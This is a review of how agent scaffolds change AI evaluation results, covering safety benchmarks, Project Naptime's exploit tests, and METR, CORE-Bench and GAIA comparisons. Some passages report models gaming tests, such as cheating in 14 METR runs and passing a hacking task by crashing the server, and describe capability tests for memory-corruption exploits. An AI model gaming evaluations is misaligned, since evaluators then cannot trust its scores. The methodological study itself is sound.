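Gringras tested six leading models on four benchmarks. These cover social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy), and whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered both directly and in three scaffolds. Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses, collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

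The pooled safety score was 75.9% for direct answers, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with a critic, a second call in which the model reviews its first answer. Both scaffolds scored within 2 points of direct answers, the margin Gringras had set in advance for a negligible difference. The critic's average, however, combines a fall of about 8 points on BBQ with a rise of about 4 on TruthfulQA.

The fourth configuration, map-reduce, scored 68.6%, a fall of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Here one call splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers. Gringras traced the text that reached each call in a sample of runs. Answer options appeared in half of the questions that entered the scaffold, but in no more than 4% of the workers' prompts. The final call received the original question and its options.

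Suppose a BBQ question asks which of two people behaved badly, but the passage doesn't say, so the right choice is "cannot be determined". A worker that never sees that choice may name one of the two, and the final call may adopt that answer. This could explain why DeepSeek V3.2's rate of biased answers on such questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9% in map-reduce, though Gringras has not shown that it does.

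To test whether the missing options mattered, Gringras added them to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. The numbers of correct answers out of 200 were:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
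| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

This format-preserving control still splits up the task and combines the answers, but it gives the workers back the options that the scaffold had removed from the question. If splitting the task had caused the whole loss, restoring the options should not have helped. For the five models combined, it recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The estimates for single models are rough. GPT-5.2's 95% interval, for example, runs from 4% to 67%.

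The paper's March 2026 version put the recovery at 40 to 89% and attributed most of the loss to the change of format. The revised version is more cautious, because the note telling workers to consider the options also changed their instructions. A further control could add a similar note without the options.

Removing the answer options probably doesn't always lower safety scores. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were higher by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from the scoring. Still, the fall in scores under map-reduce may be due less to the open-ended format than to the workers answering a different question from the one the final call had to answer.

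Another experiment included something close to a sham scaffold. Three scaffolds made the same four calls but differed in how strongly the prompts told the model to look for bias. The mildest prompts changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The strongest lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and up to 22.0 for Mistral. Models given the strongest prompts more often answered that the passage didn't contain the answer, even when it did. The wording therefore mattered more than the number of calls, although Gringras reports these results without the planned significance tests.

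### The negative control and the failed predictions

Gringras also ran the scaffolds on 500 two-option questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a particular mechanism. Gringras calls this a negative control, in the slightly different sense of a test on which the scaffolds should make no difference. If scores had fallen there too, the scaffolds would probably have been damaging performance in general.

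No scaffold lowered any model's score significantly. Map-reduce changed the average score by −0.8 points, but it switched 30.9% of the answers between right and wrong. The test was also poor at detecting damage for at least one model. Opus scored 49.2% with direct questions, about what guessing would give, so a scaffold had little knowledge to disrupt. Its score rose to 60.0% with map-reduce.

Several preregistered predictions failed:

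- **Truthfulness.** Gringras expected no change on TruthfulQA, but map-reduce lowered the score from 83.5% to 64.2%.
- **Bias.** Scaffolds were supposed to make models choose "unknown" more often when a BBQ passage left the answer open. The critic did, but ReAct did not.
- **Refusals.** The critic did not significantly increase refusals of harmless requests.
- **Complexity.** Scores did not decline steadily as scaffolds became more complex. They stayed nearly level and then dropped with map-reduce.

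As predicted, the critic reduced sycophancy, with a gain of 2.1 points. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the study, Gringras writes that the role of the answer options was an accidental discovery. This is a good reason to treat that explanation as less certain than the 7.3-point fall itself.

Scoring errors nearly added false findings. In a side test of commercial agent software, the program that extracted answers read the pronoun "I" as a choice of option I, which produced a 48-point gap between two products. The gap shrank to 15 points once Gringras corrected the program. The main study also has a possible conflict of interest, because Gringras built the test software mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. With Opus excluded, the fall in map-reduce is 5.6 points.

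### What carries over to dangerous capability tests

These effect sizes don't carry over to dangerous capability evaluations. ComtradeBench covers one kind of data retrieval, and Gringras tested no hacking, weapons or deception tasks. Even within one benchmark, the same scaffold can raise one model's score and lower another's. Map-reduce lowered Opus's score for resisting sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

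In Gringras's study, a scaffold that lost part of the question made models look less safe, but in a dangerous capability test the same loss would usually lower the score and make a model look less dangerous than it is. Before an evaluator treats a low score as reassuring, it is worth checking that every call received the file names, error messages and other details it needed.

Format controls apply most directly to multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, because an attacker doesn't get a list of possible answers. They apply less to hacking tasks, which seldom have answer options. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, models scored 85.4% with options and 76.2% without. A similar gap on weapons questions would mean multiple-choice scores overstate what a model can tell an attacker. However, some of the open-ended MMLU questions lacked information the model needed, so the true gap may be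 smaller.

No-model controls and prepared submissions are easier to transfer because they test the scaffold's code and the scorer, whatever the subject. For a hacking test, an evaluator could run the scaffold's scanners and scripts without the model, then give the scorer an empty answer, an invented one and a correct one. The prepared submissions should also include one that succeeds in an unintended way, because empty and invented answers alone would not have exposed the fault in Hamin and Edelman's logs, where models passed by crashing the server.

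## Project Naptime: a large gain in a security evaluation, taken apart

An evaluator can also mistakenly report that a model lacks an ability when the test gave the model no way to use it. In April 2024, Meta published a set of security tests on which leading language models did badly. Two months later, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown security flaws, put some of the same models in a scaffold called Naptime and reported scores up to 20 times higher. A large gain remains after a fairer comparison, but its size varies with the test, the model and the number of attempts.

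### One answer in a fixed format

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find an input that triggers a flaw planted in a program of about 100 lines. Most of the programs are randomly generated so that models cannot recall solutions from their training data.

Project Zero later reused two of the categories. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a fixed-size block of memory, called a buffer, than it can hold, and so changes whatever is stored next to it. In the overflow tests, an answer earned 0.5 for changing the neighbouring value and 1.0 for changing it to the required value. The "advanced memory corruption" tests covered a wider range of faults, and an answer earned 1 if its input crashed the program and 0 otherwise.

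GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on the overflow tests and 0.16 on the memory corruption tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states." They expected models to get better at exploitation as their coding improved.

The test format was very restrictive. The model received the program's source code and had to return a single data field containing the program's input. It could not write out any reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Meta asked the model each question several times but averaged the scores, so a model that succeeded once in ten tries earned a tenth of the credit, even though an attacker may need only one success.

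### What Naptime changed

In *Project Naptime*, Glazunov and Brand (2024) argued that security researchers work by forming a guess, testing it and revising it, and that a fair evaluation should let a model do the same. Their scaffold gave the model up to 16 steps per attempt and room to reason at each step. It also provided a code browser, a Python interpreter for exact calculations, and a debugger that ran the program and returned the result. When the model reported success, separate code checked the claim.

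In the headline result, the top score rises from 0.05 to 1.00 on the overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the memory corruption tests. Both new scores are GPT-4 Turbo's best results over up to 20 attempts, while the old ones are averages for single answers. The 0.24 also doesn't match Meta's score for GPT-4 Turbo, so it presumably belongs to another model.

Glazunov and Brand also published the figures needed for a better comparison. They reran Meta's original prompt and counted the best of 1, 10 or 20 answers, as they did for Naptime.

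### A gain that extra attempts cannot explain

These are the overflow scores with equal numbers of attempts:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

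Naptime multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by about 35 with one attempt and by five with 20 attempts. The headline's factor of 20 comes from comparing scores from different numbers of attempts.

The improvement was larger than the fivefold gain suggests, because every success with the original prompt earned only half credit. GPT-4 Turbo therefore fully solved none of the overflow tests in 20 attempts with that prompt, but it solved all of them in Naptime.

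Luck probably explains much of the half credit. To earn it, a model needed only an input whose length fell within a particular four-byte range. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.02 for one plain answer means that it earned half credit on about 4% of the tests. If 20 answers were independent guesses with that chance of success, the score would be:

0.5 × (1 − 0.96²⁰) ≈ 0.28

The actual score was 0.20, so repeated attempts worked somewhat like repeated guesses. The Gemini models' answers varied less, and these models gained almost nothing from 20 attempts. A script that submits inputs of random length, with no model involved, would be a useful control.

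GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose only from 0.19 to 0.21 with Naptime, although this small change could hide a shift from half to full solutions. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models struggle to chain several tool calls without a mistake. *Cybench* (2024) reports a similar difference between two models given direct control of a terminal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it well, while GPT-4o sometimes left out the newline character that makes a command run, and in one attempt took eight more rounds to add it.

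### A crash detector and an easier way to pass

On the memory corruption tests, part of the increase came from better scoring. A program can misuse its memory and keep running, so a scorer that looks for a crash records a failure even though the model succeeded. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it detects such an error. With the original prompt and one answer, GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 because the scorer missed fewer successes. The correction was fair, and the team applied it to both sides of the comparison.

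The team also discovered that many of the test programs had an unintended easy solution. A check on the input's characters could itself crash the program, so a model could pass without finding the planted flaw. The team removed the check and ran everything again. With the crash detector in place, GPT-4 Turbo scored:

| Condition | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, flawed tests | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
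| Naptime, flawed tests | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Original prompt, corrected tests | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, corrected tests | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The headline increase of 0.52 falls to 0.34 when both methods get 20 attempts and the same detector, and to 0.23 on the corrected tests. The easy solution therefore helped the scaffold more than it helped the plain prompt, at least for GPT-4 Turbo. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain at 20 attempts was about the same before the correction (0.25) and after it (0.26).

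The scaffold's share of the remaining increase depends on the number of attempts. On the corrected tests, Naptime scored only 0.06 higher than the plain prompt with one attempt, but 0.23 higher with 20. Going from one attempt to 20 raised the plain prompt's score by 0.06 and Naptime's by 0.23. The scaffold and the extra attempts increase each other's effect, probably because plain answers tend to repeat the same mistake, while separate Naptime attempts can follow up different ideas. Glazunov and Brand designed the scaffold with this in mind, after finding that models rarely explored several ideas well within one attempt.

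An evaluator who allowed only one attempt could have concluded that the scaffold was useless. Gemini 1.5 Pro's single-attempt score on the flawed tests was 0.28 with the plain prompt and 0.26 in Naptime, a small fall that may be chance, since the post gives no confidence intervals. With 20 attempts, the same model scored 0.35 with the plain prompt and 0.60 in Naptime.

### One added sentence

Meta's overflow prompt did not say that the model had to exploit a flaw to get full marks. Glazunov and Brand left this out of Naptime's prompt too, which kept the task description the same. They then noticed that the omission was holding back the smaller models, and tried adding one sentence stating the goal.

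With that sentence, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored up to 0.72 in 20 attempts, compared with 0.26 without it. This gain of 0.46 was nearly twice what the rest of the scaffold had added for this model. Glazunov and Brand expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve too, but report no test of this. If they were right, GPT-3.5 Turbo's near-zero gain reflects the instructions more than its ability to use tools.

They also don't report running the original prompt with the sentence added. The sentence might have helped there too, as a complete first prompt did in Huang and colleagues' concept-writing test. It clearly belongs in a test of the upper bound, though, because any attacker would know the goal and could state it.

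### What equal attempts left unequal

Project Zero handled several controls well. The team reproduced Meta's results closely before changing anything, gave both methods the same number of attempts, and corrected the scoring and the tests for both. It compared only models that were already good at using tools, and dropped the Mistral models because the scaffold did not run reliably with them. The results therefore describe models that could operate the scaffold.

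But an attempt in Naptime was much larger than one with the original prompt, which produced a short answer. Twenty Naptime attempts could involve 320 steps, with reasoning and tool output accumulating.

Glazunov and Brand report no compute-matched control, but their scores allow a rough one, by comparing one Naptime attempt of up to 16 steps with ten or 20 plain answers:

| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 plain answers | 20 plain answers | 1 Naptime attempt |
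|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Memory corruption, corrected | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

On the overflow tests, the scaffold scored far higher than repeated plain prompting. On memory corruption, it gave GPT-4 Turbo no advantage at this small budget, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with one Naptime attempt (0.22) than with ten plain answers (0.32). Naptime scored higher only with a larger budget, because its score kept rising after the plain prompt's had levelled off. Several hundred plain answers would therefore probably not have reached 0.55, but this is an extrapolation from 20 answers.

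How a scaffold divides its steps among attempts also matters. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 on the flawed tests with 20 attempts of 16 steps. Doubling the number of attempts raised the score to 0.68, while doubling the length of each attempt instead raised it to 0.76, apparently on the same tests. Both changes allowed at most 640 steps, so longer attempts used the steps better in this one comparison.

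The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular have since studied much longer attempts at hacking tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones in the same type of scaffold, but AISI could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

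### The missing conditions

Naptime switched on visible reasoning, tools and feedback from the running program all at once. To separate them, an experimenter could start from the original prompt and add one ingredient at a time:

| Condition | What the change in score would measure |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, corrected tests, crash detector | Starting point |
| Add the sentence stating the goal | Clearer instructions |
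| Add room to reason before answering | Visible reasoning |
| Add a pass or fail after each answer, with a chance to revise | Feedback |
| Add Python | Exact calculation |
| Add the debugger and code browser | Detailed information about the program |

Each condition should have the same total number of tokens, so a condition with short answers would get more attempts. Because the ingredients interact, the experimenter should also start from the full scaffold and remove the ingredients one at a time.

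A useful further condition would be a sham debugger that returns output of the same length from a different program. Because that output might mislead the model, a second sham could reply only that the run had finished. The overflow tests largely require working out the right length for an input, so visible reasoning and Python might explain most of the gain on them, and the debugger might add little.

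The random-input script and a negative control would both check the tests themselves. In the negative control, the models attempt copies of the programs with the planted flaw repaired. Any crash in these repaired copies would have exposed the easy solution before it affected the results.

A capable agent may rebuild a tool that testers remove. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an ablation on two sets of hacking puzzles in which testers removed a scaffold's Python, command-line or text-editing tools. Scores fell only slightly because the models found simple workarounds, though they used more tokens without the Python and command-line tools. So a small drop in score doesn't mean that the tool's function was unimportant.

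### Later experiments that separated feedback

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the missing feedback condition with newer models. Agents had to find inputs that would make real programs reach a specified point in their code. They attempted the same 60 tasks with and without a checker that reported how close each input had come. Across seven models in the Claude Code scaffold, feedback raised the average success rate from 19.3% to 36.4%.

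The effect of feedback varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from five tasks to 21, while Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model without feedback, went only from 30 to 33. Feedback also helped much less in Terminus 2, a simpler scaffold, where the average for five models rose from 3.2% to 7.2% and nearly all of the increase came from DeepSeek. Some of the benefit may come from persistence, since Shi and colleagues found that agents without feedback sometimes stopped after a near miss, with no way to tell that they had failed. Both conditions had the same 24-hour limit, but token use may have differed.

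*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), another security benchmark, is a better test of whether feedback helps only by giving the agent another attempt. Agents that failed a task tried again with a fresh context and lessons from the failed attempt, and success rates rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. The paper attributes the gain to the content of the feedback, because second attempts without feedback usually failed too.

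### What became of the 2024 conclusion

Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) responded to Naptime a month later in Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. They acknowledged that their benchmark used a plain prompt and that tools and scaffolding could improve the results, but left both to future work. They still judged that models gave no dramatic help with exploiting software flaws. They also wrote that finding flaws in real software requires feedback from analysis tools, which they considered beyond current models. GPT-4 Turbo had just used such feedback successfully in Naptime, though only on toy programs.

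Project Zero's practical judgement was close to Meta's. Glazunov and Brand called the models' abilities "rather basic" and thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they could matter to working security researchers. Meta may well have been right about what the models of April 2024 could do in the real world, but its low scores were weak evidence for that view, because one of those models could get full marks on the overflow tests under better conditions.

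The conclusion soon went out of date. Naptime developed into a project called Big Sleep, whose team reported an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in early October 2024 (Google Project Zero, 2024). SQLite's developers fixed it the same day.

By December 2026, AISI was testing models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12 out of 12 in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is evidence of their capabilities but doesn't show what they would do for a member of the public.

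## Standard scaffolds against specialised ones: METR, CORE-Bench and GAIA

Project Zero's scaffold revealed an ability that Meta's plain prompt did not. Evaluators who test every major new model also risk missing abilities, though less severely, because they can rarely design a scaffold for each model. Many use one general-purpose scaffold for everything, which makes models easy to compare. But the scores will understate what a model can do if a scaffold built for that model or task works much better.

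The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress in AI during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, and that METR misses this gain by not testing them. But METR has tested both more than once and found no clear gain.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a human expert needs) that METR predicts a model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of its measurements use one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct, named after the prompting method, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then carries out only the highest-rated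 action.

In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with the same model in Codex. Codex is also a simple loop but has a better file-editing tool. Claude Code can start extra copies of the model to search code or plan. Both Codex and Claude Code have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and their makers have optimised them for their own models.

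METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%.

METR also looked for faults that could have held the commercial scaffolds back. It read the logs of tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. This search could only help the commercial scaffolds, so it cannot explain why they showed no advantage.

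A language model scanned every run for cheating, and a person reviewed the runs it flagged. When METR reviewed runs for its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found 14 in which the model had cheated. Counting them as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

The token budget could also have distorted the comparison. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt in both scaffolds, and its score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by that limit. METR repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary estimate barely changed.

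METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so the comparison set each commercial scaffold against the METR scaffold that seemed to suit the model best. It therefore does not show that one fixed scaffold is enough for every model. METR also calls its connections to Claude Code and Codex rough, and thinks that extra instructions not to give up early could moderately improve the results.

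One could also object that METR tested GPT-5 and not GPT-5-Codex, a version meant for Codex. METR doubts that this version would have more than doubled the horizon. Its result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model of the same kind, supports this view. That model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold and less than an hour in Codex, although the two sets of tasks were not identical.

### What 50.7% of bootstrap samples means

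A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks and runs used. METR resamples its results at random, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the horizons, and repeats both steps many times.

A share of 50.7% means the two estimates are almost equal. By convention, a difference is significant if one scaffold wins in at least 97.5% of the samples. The Codex result favours Triframe, but a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

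The share does not reveal how large a difference the data can rule out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two experiments compare Claude Code with ReAct and both produce a share of 50.7%:

| | 95% interval for Claude Code's horizon divided by ReAct's |
|---|---|
| Precise experiment | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| Imprecise experiment | 0.56 to 1.81 |

"No significant difference" describes both results, but the precise experiment shows that the scaffolds are nearly equal, while the imprecise one is compatible with Claude Code adding 80% to the horizon or cutting it by almost half. To claim equality, an evaluator needs to set a margin in advance and show that the whole interval lies inside it, as Gringras did with a margin of 2 points.

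METR's intervals for single horizons are wide. METR (2026) put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on its January task suite, with an interval from 170 to 729. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both scaffolds similarly, so the interval for the ratio of their horizons should be narrower.

A test that pairs results by task can detect a difference even when the intervals overlap. When METR moved its evaluations to new software, GPT-4o's horizon on the older tasks fell from 9.2 minutes (interval 4.2 to 18.1) to 6.0 minutes (2.8 to 12.4). These intervals overlap heavily, but a paired test found that both GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. METR took this as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. On its larger suite, the horizons were nearly the same with the old and new software. A paired test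 of the Claude Code and Codex results would need no new runs.

The same proportional change in time horizon also reflects different changes in ability at different horizon lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. GPT-4o's horizon fell by a third within that range, so the drop may reflect a smaller loss of ability than a fall by a third would at several hours.

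### CORE-Bench: 42%, 78% and 95%

CORE-Bench, one of the tests on the HAL leaderboard, gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In December 2025, the HAL team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold, and 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code.

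Corrections to the scoring then raised the score from 78% to 95%. The change of scaffold accounts for 36 of the 53 points and the corrections for the other 17. The original scorer accepted answers within a range based on three trial runs. If all three had given the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Other questions were ambiguous. The team accepted the model's answers on eight affected tasks and removed a ninth, whose data was no longer online.

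The corrected 95% should not be compared with the original 42%, because the old scorer may have rejected some of CORE-Agent's correct answers too. The 42% and 78% scores at least came from the same scorer. Regrading the CORE-Agent runs would show whether the 36-point gap between them is accurate.

Other models changed by different amounts, in per cent:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
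| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | about 42 |

The gain for Opus 4.5 is 16 of the 45 tasks, which is too large to attribute to chance. The other changes are between four and eight tasks, and any one of them could be due to chance. But the contrast between the large gain for Opus 4.5 and the small loss for Opus 4.1 is hard to attribute to chance, so Claude Code's effect apparently depends on the model (a statistical interaction).

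The HAL team offers two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. The team had assumed that one scaffold could serve all models, but after this result it began to consider using different scaffolds for different models.

### GAIA: the gap depends on the tools

GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web or reading files. Starace preregistered the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, then tested five models in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, one model call plans, another acts and a third judges the answer, and the scaffold can send the work back for another round. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes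 a plan without using tools, and a fresh call carries it out.

On the 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each, the scores in per cent were:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

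The largest gap between scaffolds running the same model is 28 points, for Opus. The scores exclude attempts ended by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. The fault ended 43 of Opus's 258 attempts in Planner-Actor-Rater and none in ReAct. Counting those 43 attempts as failures would shrink the gap to 14 points, and counting them all as successes would widen it to 31.

Starace rejected the prediction about stronger models because Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the structured scaffolds. But the ReAct scaffold had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The gap for Opus could therefore come from the tools, the loop or both.

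Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had the same tools, so the difference between them is a cleaner measure of the effect of scaffold structure. That difference is 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as Starace predicted. Gemini fits this pattern less well, with an 11-point difference in the opposite direction from Haiku's. The study is good evidence that the best scaffold varies by model, but weak evidence that stronger models remain just as sensitive to scaffold structure.

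Averaged over the five models, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt on these questions, compared with 9 and 6 in the other scaffolds, and it produced more text. A lack of computation therefore does not explain its low scores. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual. Repeating the test with reasoning on, and with ReAct given the same tools as the others, would address both problems.

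### Similar pass rates, very different token use

Vats and Golev compared three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%. The largest gap, 8 points, has a 95% interval from 0 to 18, so the true difference could be more than twice as large.

The design also made a small gap more likely, because Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, while the instructions in commercial scaffolds differ a good deal. Averages may also hide differences between types of task. When the task was to write a new program, OpenHands succeeded in 11 of 16 attempts (69%) and the other two scaffolds in 6 of 16 each (38%). Chance could easily have produced this difference, since there were few attempts and it was the most striking of eight categories.

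With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million. They took a similar number of turns, so most of the difference comes from the amount of text in each turn. Some of it may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. OpenCode's total includes text the provider had cached, and Goose gives only a single total of its own. Cached text usually costs less, so the difference in actual bills may be well below 40-fold.

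A scaffold that uses more tokens does not necessarily score better. Vats and Golev cite results for Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where one scaffold used 256.9 million input tokens and scored 52.1%, while another used 3.9 million and scored 57.8%. But an evaluator who gives every scaffold the same small token budget may stop those that need more tokens before they finish, and conclude that they are worse.

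### Why the studies disagree

Opus 4.5 in Claude Code appears in both the METR and the CORE-Bench comparisons. It gained 36 points on CORE-Bench but showed no clear advantage in METR's comparison. Tuning the model for Claude Code cannot be the whole explanation for this difference, because METR tested the same combination, though possibly in a different version. Apart from imprecision in METR's result, the most likely causes are differences in the tasks and in the scaffolds that Claude Code was compared with.

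Much of the answer is probably that CORE-Agent works poorly with Opus 4.5. The HAL team built the benchmark when the best agents scored about 20%, and detailed instructions that suited those agents may restrict a stronger one. If Opus 4.5 were run on CORE-Bench in METR's ReAct scaffold, a score near 78% would mean that CORE-Agent had been lowering the model's score, while a score near 42% would mean that Claude Code gives the model particular help with these tasks. Removing the detailed instructions from CORE-Agent would test the HAL team's own explanation.

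The type of task may matter too. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in programming, machine learning and security, whereas CORE-Bench requires an agent to get other people's research software working. Evaluators could test this by running the same three scaffolds on both sets of tasks.

METR's tasks may also be poor at showing differences between scaffolds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A modest improvement in the scaffold would show up mainly on the remaining third. Evaluators could use separate runs to identify tasks of medium difficulty, then compare the scaffolds on those.

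Differences in tuning effort are harder to measure, but *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) shows how a small piece of specialised control can help. It tested scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. A scaffold written for these games outperformed a general one, even with the newer model GPT-5.6-sol, although the specialised scaffold contained no extra rules or solutions. When Rodionov had a script rather than the model decide when to restart a lost game, the general scaffold recovered about 34–60% of the gap. Part of the specialised scaffold's advantage therefore came from reliably following a procedure that the model had already read. To measure the effect of tuning, an evaluator could tune each scaffold on practice tasks for the same number of hours and plot its score against the hours spent.

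METR's explanation is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes along, while METR's tasks run with no user present. In the logs, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although nobody was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway, whereas a user would probably have asked it to try again.

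A script could replace the user, and Rodionov tested something similar. Rodionov changed the instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then reminded the agent of the goal and sent it back to work, without giving advice about the task. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort, but scores on Terminal-Bench changed little. The agent also used more computation, so the pause itself may not have caused the gain.

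A trial with real users would test METR's explanation more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave people eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. It randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A similar trial that assigned people different scaffolds with the same model could show whether Claude Code's advantage appears only when someone guides it.

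### How METR chooses a scaffold now

Before measuring a model's time horizon, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose between scaffolds such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and to repair faults that cause spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set and checks the results for cheating and for signs that the model ran short of tokens. An evaluator who lacks the resources for all this can still run one alternative scaffold, as Starace recommends, to find out whether a score depends heavily on the original scaffold.

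METR has also changed its tasks, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November on a set that includes much longer tasks. On the January suite, METR had estimated that the horizon doubled about every 131 days from 2023 onwards. At that rate, an evaluator whose scaffold halved a model's horizon would be a little over four months behind in judging what the model can do.

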